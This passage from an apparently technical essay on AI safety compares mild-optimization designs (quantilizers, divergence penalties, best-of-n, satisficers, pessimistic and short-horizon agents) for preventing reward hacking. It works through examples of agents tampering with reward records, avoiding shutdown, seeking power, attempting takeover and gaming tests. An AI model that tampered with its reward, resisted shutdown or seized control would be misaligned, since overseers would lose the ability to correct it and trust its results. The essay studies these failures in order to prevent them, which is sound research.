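
| t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
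|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can get the same gain in reward with less and less divergence by aiming for rarer and larger errors. Its true value hardly changes, because it behaves like the original model nearly all the time. For example, if one in a million of the original model's outputs writes a reading of a million into the reward record, a divergence limit of 0.01 nats lets the agent produce such outputs 0.16% of the time, which adds about 1,600 to its average reward.

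Very strong quantilizing also fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers an agent that draws from all outputs with a reward above t, which amounts to a quantilizer whose q shrinks as t rises. If the error X is independent of the true value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value approaches that of the original model as t rises, because almost every extreme reward is then due to an extreme error. The 1/q limit still holds at a fixed q.

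The more favourable result for light-tailed errors also assumes that the errors are independent of true value. In one counterexample from the paper, V follows a normal distribution and large errors occur only when V is between −1 and 1. Both quantities have light tails, but selecting for extreme rewards again gains no true value, because all the extreme rewards come from mediocre outputs. An intervention violates independence even more clearly, because it raises the measured reward while the work remains undone.

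The experiments tested two existing reward models for heavy tails, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards for 16,000 outputs from a Llama 7B chat model were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Random token sequences gave similar results for the Pythia model and less clear results for Starling. A search found text that Starling overrated, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing the best example 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible text, so it cannot rule out worse examples.

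### What a chi-squared penalty adds

The chi-squared divergence is the agent's average likelihood ratio, minus one. It has no logarithm to shrink very large ratios, so rare actions count for much more. A quantilizer with q = 0.135 has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1, or about 6.4. An agent that intervenes with probability α adds about α²/p to its divergence. With p at one in a million, a limit of 6.4 permits the agent to intervene with probability √(6.4/1,000,000), or about 0.25%.

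This is about 70 times lower than the 18% that the KL limit permits, but 340 times higher than the quantilizer's chance. A policy reaches it only if the false reading is unlimited. In the example with ordinary rewards between 0 and 0.9, the best policy under this chi-squared limit intervenes about 18 times in a million when the false reading is 1, and about 86 times in a million when it is 2.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this divergence. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r, above zero, in the situations that a base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, their theorem states:

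gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and r is 0.8. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 raises the average proxy score by 1.16 standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of 2.33. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.3 standard deviations. At q = 0.1 the proxy gain is larger, but the guaranteed minimum true gain is slightly negative.

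However, a measured correlation gives little information about rare interventions. If one action in a million has a false reading of 1,000 standard deviations, it adds as much variance as all the other actions combined, so the true correlation is much lower than it seems. Designers who estimated r from 10,000 samples would probably miss it.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply their penalty to the share of time the agent spends in each situation, which they call its occupancy measure, rather than to each choice. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, into situations far from those the base policy reached. Kosoy's quantilal control also limits shares of time, but it limits the largest ratio, while the chi-squared penalty limits an average.

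Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence by training a second neural network to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. They tested the method in five environments, with five training runs in each. Higher numbers are better in every row, and each penalty's results are for the strength that worked best.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
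|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every agent without a penalty ended up with less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway so that the cars already on it could go faster. The occupancy penalty beat the base policy in every environment. Its lead over the KL penalty in RLHF is too small to mean much, since the KL result varied between runs by about twice that difference. In RLHF, the chatbot gives a single reply and no later situations follow, so the two kinds of penalty differ only in the divergence used.

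The tomato environment comes closest to a reward intervention. A robot earns true reward for watering plants, but it also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. The chi-squared penalty was better than the KL penalty at keeping the robot watering plants. However, the programmers built the sprinkler into a small world, as with the corrupt tile in Everitt and colleagues' gridworld.

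All these methods also look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer with only a proxy could not do this, and calculating the strength the theorem suggests requires knowing r.

### How true quality changes as n grows

Several experiments measured how the true quality of language model outputs changes as n grows. With a weak reward model, quality often rises and then falls, but with a strong one it can still be well above the original model's after thousands of samples.

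*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, but also that one of them has a badly inflated score. Suppose the scores have a root-mean-square error of ε under the original model. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n. The average error of the chosen output is therefore at most ε√n. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.5 at n = 100 and covers the whole scale at n = 400. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow this way, apart from logarithmic factors.

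They tested best-of-n on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge exam (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). For each problem, they generated about 20,000 answers with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, then repeatedly drew samples of 8,192 from those answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the original model, with figures in brackets for a repair they call InferenceTimePessimism.

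| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 (0.9) | −5.6 (−0.7) | 3.3 (3.4) |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 (5.6) | 7.6 (14.3) | 15.4 (18.4) |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 (12.0) | 25.4 (24.5) | 41.7 (41.5) |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 (12.4) | 16.2 (21.1) | 21.7 (26.7) |

Best-of-8,192 did worse than the original model only with the smallest reward model. On GSM8K with that reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the score kept rising. Many of the differences between the two methods are within the margin of error, which is about 5 or 6 points for MMLU.

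The repair resembles a quantilizer in an important way:

1. Sample answers from the original model to estimate a threshold score λ.
2. Give each answer a weight of zero if its score is below λ, and of (score − λ)/β if it is above. Choose λ so that the weights average one.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance.

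The weight is the answer's likelihood ratio, so if scores have a maximum, the ratio has one too. This rule is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. The setting β determines how hard it optimizes, and drawing more samples only brings it closer to the intended distribution. A sampled quantilizer has the same advantage, because a larger sample doesn't change q. With ordinary best-of-n, drawing more samples also increases the selection pressure.

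*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows, whether it starts by rising or falling. Suppose an output's true reward equals its score percentile, as a fraction, except that the top 5% of outputs have a true reward of 0. The average true reward then peaks at 0.62 when n is 4 and drops to 0.07 when n is 50.

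Khalaf and colleagues confirmed the rise and fall with small Pythia models. A 1.4-billion-parameter model had written 12,600 answers to each prompt, and they scored the answers to 800 prompts with much smaller reward models. In some runs the true reward peaked and then fell. In others the reward model was so poor that any selection lowered the true reward, so the original model did best. Their remedy, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a set of answers with known true rewards. This works if designers can score some answers accurately, but a rare intervention might not appear in that set.

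Researchers have also studied two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks randomly among the n samples, favouring those with higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that it approaches the best policy under a KL penalty as n grows, and that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Because it chooses one of n draws, the likelihood ratio is at most n, even if the false reading is enormous. As n grows, this cap loosens and the weakness of the KL penalty returns. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples, and its likelihood ratio is at most the average number drawn.

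A fourth fix is to lower the scores pessimistically before choosing a response. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K again rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic version kept improving.

### Agents that must act before they get a score

These experiments on language models test flawed scoring of text, not interference with the scoring process. An answer to a mathematics problem, for example, cannot change its own score. The "true" reward in such experiments is also sometimes only a better reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward in their RLHF test and found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

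More importantly, sampled text is harmless until somebody uses it, while an agent may have to carry out a plan before it gets a score. Suppose a developer lets an agent attempt a task 100 times and keeps the best attempt, with p at 0.001. The chance that at least one attempt includes an intervention is 9.5%, even if the developer then picks an attempt at random instead of keeping the best. If that intervention gives the agent lasting control of its reward, discarding the attempt does not undo it. The developer can avoid this by predicting the scores before running any attempts, or by running them in a simulation that the agent cannot escape or affect from inside.

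Reinforcement learning involves many more attempts. Even if p stayed at one in a million, a million training runs would have a 63% chance of including at least one intervention. Training would then reward the agent for that intervention and make it more likely in later runs. A KL penalty limits how likely it can become, but with a budget of a few nats and a large enough false reading, that limit is far above one in a million.

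## Do other ways of limiting optimization do better?

Some do better under particular conditions, but none does better in every case. A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor has a stronger guarantee against drastic reward interventions, but nobody can run the full design. Shortening the planning horizon probably reduces performance less than using a quantilizer does, and developers have already tested it on language models, but it has no guarantee.

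| Design | What makes a drastic intervention improbable | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution | p is small compared with q |
| Satisficer | Nothing, unless its candidate plans come from a trusted source | Many honest plans clear the threshold |
| Aspiration-based agent | Explicit limits and safety criteria | The agent's world model predicts the intervention and the criteria count it as bad |
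| Pessimistic agent | Anything unprecedented might end all reward | The agent takes that possibility seriously enough |
| Risk-averse agent | Failed interventions are costly | Interventions are risky and honest work pays reliably |
| Short-horizon agent | Later gains do not count | The intervention takes several steps, and overseers don't reward the early ones |

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

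A satisficer's safety depends on how it chooses a plan that clears its threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes one that takes the first such plan it finds, and Turner and Tadepalli analyse one that picks uniformly at random among all such plans. Neither version accounts for what people would do, so neither keeps interventions rare.

Designers could fix this by drawing the candidates from human behaviour. A satisficer that draws plans from this base distribution until one clears the threshold acts exactly like a quantilizer whose q is the share of the distribution above the threshold. In the thousand-plan example, a threshold of 0.81 gives about a 1% chance of intervention. At 0.895, only six honest plans and the intervention clear the threshold, so the chance rises to 14%. At 0.95, only the intervention clears it, so the satisficer always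 chooses the intervention.

Setting q directly avoids a problem with score thresholds. To set a threshold, designers have to know the highest score an honest plan can reach, and if they set it even slightly above that, they make the intervention certain.

### Aiming for a target

An aspiration-based agent tries to make an expected total equal a target, rather than maximize it or meet a minimum. If the target is 1,000 paperclips and a plan already averages 1,000, the agent has no reason to keep making success slightly more certain.

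SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, describes the simplest version of the algorithm:

1. For every situation and action, calculate the lowest and highest expected total that the agent could still achieve.
2. Give each action its own target, which is the value in its range closest to the current target.
3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower.
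4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their average equal the current target.
5. After acting, put the new target at the same relative position in the new range, and repeat.

In SatisfIA's example, an agent shops for apples, which come in packs of three. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which arrives in time only two times out of three. At the market it buys one or two packs. Walking gives an average of 3 to 6 apples, public transport 2 to 4, and staying at home 0. Suppose the target is one apple. The agent could stay at home half the time and otherwise take public transport, buying one pack if it arrives in time. The average is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3 = 1, although the agent never ends up with exactly one apple.

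The guarantee covers only this average, so individual outcomes can still be extreme. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature, which could hit the target on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm above is meant to avoid this by using intermediate actions, but an agent can hit the target without them.

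*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The target is then a region instead of a number. For d quantities, the agent finds d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in that region, then steers between them. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search for reference policies takes, but in their experiments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d.

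The extension also lets designers limit the probability of an event. They could require the work to succeed at least 90% of the time and the reward record to be altered at most 0.1% of the time. This limits interventions directly and needs no base distribution. But designers have to specify which states count as an altered record, and the agent needs the correct probability of every transition. If its world model leaves out some way of altering the record, the limit does not cover it. A quantilizer's bound, by contrast, holds even if the agent's predictions are wrong.

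The quantity the agent targets also matters. An agent that targets a sensor reading of 0.8 can succeed just as fully by writing 0.8 into the record as by doing the task, whereas a false reading does not help an agent that targets a number of apples in its world model.

### Adding explicit safety criteria

Many policies can meet the same target, and Dima and colleagues use that freedom to favour safer ones. One of their criteria is the disordering potential of a state, which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. It is the highest entropy, or unpredictability, that any policy could give the sequence of future states. With H for this potential, the calculation works backwards from the end of the task:

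- H = 0 in a state where the task has ended.
- H(state) = ln[sum of e<sup>H(action)</sup> over the available actions].
- H(action) = the average of H over the next states, plus the unpredictability of which one follows.

If chance plays no part, H is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still available. An agent with ten choices at each of three remaining steps has H = ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and a switched-off agent has H = 0. Taking control of the power supply and the reward record would probably raise H a lot.

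Dima and colleagues warn against simply minimizing such a measure, since that would be another form of maximization. They suggest choosing actions at random, with probability proportional to e<sup>−βg</sup>, where g is the total of the safety penalties and β sets how much they count. If β is 1 and H is the only penalty, an action that leaves 1,000 courses open is a thousandth as likely to be chosen as one that leaves a single course open.

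That is a strong preference, but it doesn't limit the total probability of interventions. A thousand such actions would together be as likely as one harmless action, whereas a quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on the number of interventions. Another of Dima and colleagues' criteria penalizes KL divergence from a default policy learned from people, and would have the same weaknesses as other KL penalties.

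### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter designed a pessimistic agent that avoids unprecedented events even if nobody has listed them. It has a mentor, usually a person, who can act in its place. The agent works as follows:

1. Rank the possible models of the world by how probable they are given the data, and keep the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a set level.
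2. Judge each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts for it.
3. Find the policy for which this lowest figure is highest.
4. Follow that policy, or hand the decision to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better.

Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, and an agent has two models of what happens if it alters the reward record. The first, which has a probability of 99.9%, predicts a reward of 1 per step forever. The second, which has a probability of 0.1%, predicts a reward of 0 forever. An ordinary agent weights the two predictions by probability, expects 0.999 per step from tampering, and tampers. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models assumes the worst case, in which tampering earns 0, and does honest work. If it added models in order of probability only until their total reached 99%, it would leave out the second model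 and tamper.

Both models make the same predictions until somebody alters the record, so data cannot rule out the second model before then. This kind of uncertainty permits an imitator to behave in ways that no person has, but it gives a pessimistic agent a reason to avoid such behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a given unprecedented event if it considers models of this kind. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Its limit on risk is better than a quantilizer's p/q bound in one respect, because it covers the agent's whole lifetime instead of a single draw.

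The protection does not cover anything the mentor has already done. Once the mentor has padded a record without disaster, the agent has evidence that padding records is safe. A more pessimistic agent also asks for help more often. And the agent must compare policies across an enormous set of possible worlds, so the theorem describes an ideal rather than a practical program.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses a related idea, minimax regret. The agent assumes that an adversary will choose the world in which it falls furthest short of the best possible result. According to the paper, the purest versions of this approach would probably lose a lot of performance, but researchers may be able to reduce this loss while keeping the safety benefits.

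### Preferring a safe payoff

In 2026, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, discussed training AI systems to be risk-averse. A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed modest payoff to a gamble with a higher average payoff. Such an agent might keep working honestly rather than try to seize control, because the attempt could fail.

Suppose an agent values a payoff x at 1 − e<sup>−x</sup>, which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. Honest work yields a certain payoff of 1, which the agent values at 0.63. A successful takeover yields a million, which it values at almost exactly 1, and a failed one yields nothing. The agent therefore attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 63%. An agent that cared only about the average payoff would attempt one at any chance above one in a million.

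Developers could raise the threshold by rewarding honest work more. A guaranteed payoff of 4.6 would raise it to 99%. But the agent would still have a threshold, as a maximizer does, and a more capable agent may cross it.

Risk aversion discourages interventions that are likely to fail, but it can also make small, safe ones more attractive because they make the reward more secure. Suppose honest work yields a reward of either 0 or 2 with equal probability, while quietly changing the record guarantees 1. Both average 1, but the risk-averse agent values the honest work at 0.43 and the tampering at 0.63.

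### What Turner proved about power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli use Pac-Man to illustrate the tendency to seek power. This tendency matters for reward interventions because the most drastic ones involve protecting the agent from its operators. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) shows that most possible goals favour seeking power under a wide range of decision rules.

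The formal result compares two sets of outcomes, A and B, where B contains n copies of A. In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death and B contains the cherry and the apple, so n is 2. For any assignment of rewards to outcomes, at least n times as many ways of shuffling those rewards make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A as make it more likely to choose from A than from B.

Turner and Tadepalli prove this for every rule whose choices depend only on the expected rewards of the available options. Their result covers maximizers, satisficers, Boltzmann agents, and even agents that minimize reward. It covers minimizers because most shuffles don't give death the lowest reward either.

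A quantilizer's choices also depend on its base distribution, so the result needs a separate proof for quantilizers. Turner and Tadepalli prove it only for a uniform distribution over the options. They conjecture that it also holds whenever each outcome in B is at least as probable as every outcome in A.

A human base distribution can easily violate that condition. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off or avoid it in one of two ways. Human workers would accept 90% of the time and choose each way of avoiding it 5% of the time. The table shows how often the agent accepts, with q at 0.5 for both quantilizers. Each row covers two of the six ways to assign three different rewards to the three options.

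| Where accepting ranks | Maximizer | Quantilizer, uniform | Quantilizer, human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Second | 0% | 33% | 90% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The maximizer and the uniform quantilizer favour avoiding shutdown in four of the six cases, while the quantilizer based on human workers favours accepting shutdown in all six. But this protection disappears if q is too small. At q = 0.05, any way of avoiding shutdown that ranks first fills the whole top fraction, so the quantilizer based on human workers acts exactly like the maximizer.

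The theorem therefore does not show that quantilizers in general seek power. It is also based on a count of possible goals, not on how likely developers are to give an agent each one.

The tendency to seek power also depends on how capable the agent is. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, most rewards based on what the agent sees after 1,000 steps favour leaving the first room, because there is far more to see outside it. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the room under any of the rewards Turner and Tadepalli considered. They expect better algorithms to show the tendency more strongly. They also say their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking agents.

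### An agent need not maximize to go too far

These theorems make more precise a common objection to mild optimization, that an agent can take a goal too far without maximizing anything. A system asked to hold a room at 20 degrees could seize the building's power supply to do it. If many of the plans that reach a target involve gaining control, an agent that picks among them at random will often gain control.

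Jobst Heitzig, who developed the aspiration algorithm with Dima and colleagues, accepts that Turner's results apply to maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers. But he recommends using explicit safety criteria, rather than plain randomization, to choose among the plans that meet the target. Some of those criteria should measure how much power the agent has. He also questioned Turner's broader claim that no scheme based on expected utility avoids the tendency, because he had seen no formal proof and suspected that the argument assumed a uniformly random choice.

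Heitzig concedes too much about quantilizers, since the proof covers only uniform base distributions. His doubt about the broader claim also seems misplaced, because Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers maximizers, which do not choose at random. But his main reply still works, because a rule that penalizes power uses information besides expected reward, so the theorem does not apply to it. This removes one argument against the design but does not show that the design is safe. Its safety still depends on whether the criteria recognize a dangerous plan.

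Turner's own thesis introduces one possible criterion, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. Taking over a company's computers would greatly increase that ability, so the penalty would be large. In small grid worlds, the penalty produced cautious behaviour even when the other tasks were generated at random, and it also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Turner does not claim that the method reliably prevents power-seeking.

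Power is also hard to measure. Heitzig points out that counting every state an agent could reach may take too much computation, but hopes an approximation would be good enough.

### Could a mild optimizer build a maximizer?

MIRI's argument that a quantilizer would rarely hand its work to a maximizer assumes that people rarely do so. That assumption is least plausible for work on AI, because machine learning engineers train programs to maximize rewards as part of their job. If 5% of their plans for a task involve starting such a program, and those plans score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose one up to half the time. Most of these programs would be harmless when engineers run them, but the quantilizer would favour those with the highest expected reward. Designers would have to remove such plans from the base distribution or check each new program separately.

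Safety criteria can also miss the problem. Disordering potential measures what the agent itself could still cause, so it might fall if the agent handed control to a successor whose behaviour it could predict, since the agent's own influence would shrink. A pessimistic agent is better protected, as long as its mentor has never started such a successor.

Demski and Garrabrant observe that a system's own optimization produces adversaries only once it is powerful enough. An agent could therefore seem safe in tests at a large q even if a smaller q, which makes it optimize harder, would lead it to build an adversary.

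### Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind judged that satisficers and quantilizers were unlikely to be worth the performance they would lose, but did not measure this loss. It was more favourable to limiting the planning horizon, which it described as avoiding optimization over long periods without reducing performance over shorter ones. It did not formally rank the methods, but noted that most remain untested in frontier systems, except for limiting the planning horizon combined with feedback from an overseer.

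*MONA* (2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training rewards the whole sequence if the program passes, so the model can learn to write tests that are easy to pass. MONA stops the later result from affecting the training of the earlier step. Instead, an overseer rewards the tests according to how useful they look. Easy tests then get no extra reward, even if the overseer never notices that the model could exploit them.

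The same change would discourage the ten-step intervention on a company's computers. Suppose an honest step gives a reward of 0.8 and each of the ten steps gives 0.5, but the altered record then raises the reward to 1 for each of the next 1,000 steps. An agent trained on the whole sequence would give up 3 units of reward to gain 200, but an agent trained on one step at a time would have no incentive to begin, because the first step loses 0.3 and the later gains don't count toward its reward.

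The overseer's approval has to supply the foresight that training no longer provides. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a naive short-horizon agent might be unable to make long-term plans. Approval can help because people often recognize a good step they would not have thought of. But a very powerful agent might still exploit the overseer, and it has as much incentive as before to intervene when doing so raises its reward within a single step.

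*MONA* also states that the method guarantees nothing, even with perfect optimization. A longer horizon does not always lead to more reward, so nobody can prove in general that a shorter one rules out a particular class of reward hacks. An agent could still stumble on such a hack. According to the paper, this is much less dangerous than deliberate search, because long-term hacks that look good to people are hard to find without planning.

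### When severe harm justifies the cost

Whether a quantilizer gives up too much reward depends on how much harm an intervention would do. Suppose the ordinary plans have the same rewards as in the thousand-plan example, p is one in a million and q is 0.1. The quantilizer gets a reward of about 0.855 per task and intervenes at most once in 100,000 tasks. A maximizer gets 0.9 unless it finds an intervention that gets past every other safeguard.

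If an intervention only wastes the task, the maximizer is better than the quantilizer as long as interventions occur in less than about 5% of tasks. If an intervention does 1,000 units of harm, the maximizer is better only if interventions occur less than once in about 18,000 tasks. Developers would find it hard to show that their safeguards were that reliable. If the harm exceeds about 85,000 units, even the quantilizer could do more harm than good, so it would need a base distribution with a smaller p.

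The performance loss is small here because a tenth of human plans are nearly as good as the best. If only one in a million attempts at a research problem succeeds, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a million, and p would have to be far smaller. Google DeepMind's judgement seems right for problems like that and for tasks beyond human ability. It is less convincing for routine work with severe risks, such as operating part of a power grid, where competent people usually do well already.

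High performance does not always require a very small q. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* plans for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 that is based on the work of skilled adults would choose plans that are, on average, at the 99th percentile of that work. This comparison holds for single decisions, but the gain would be smaller if the agent drew one plan for a long task.

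Developers could also combine the two methods. Quantilizing each step of the ten-step intervention at q = 0.1 can make the agent certain to complete the plan if it looks ahead. Suppose instead that the agent ranks each step only by the overseer's immediate approval, and that this approval is unrelated to whether the step belongs to the intervention. Each of the first nine steps then stays about 10% likely, as it is among human workers. Even if the last step raises its own approval and becomes certain, the chance of completing the plan is about one in a billion. That equals the upper limit when the agent draws a whole plan at once, but here the agent can still select good actions at every step.
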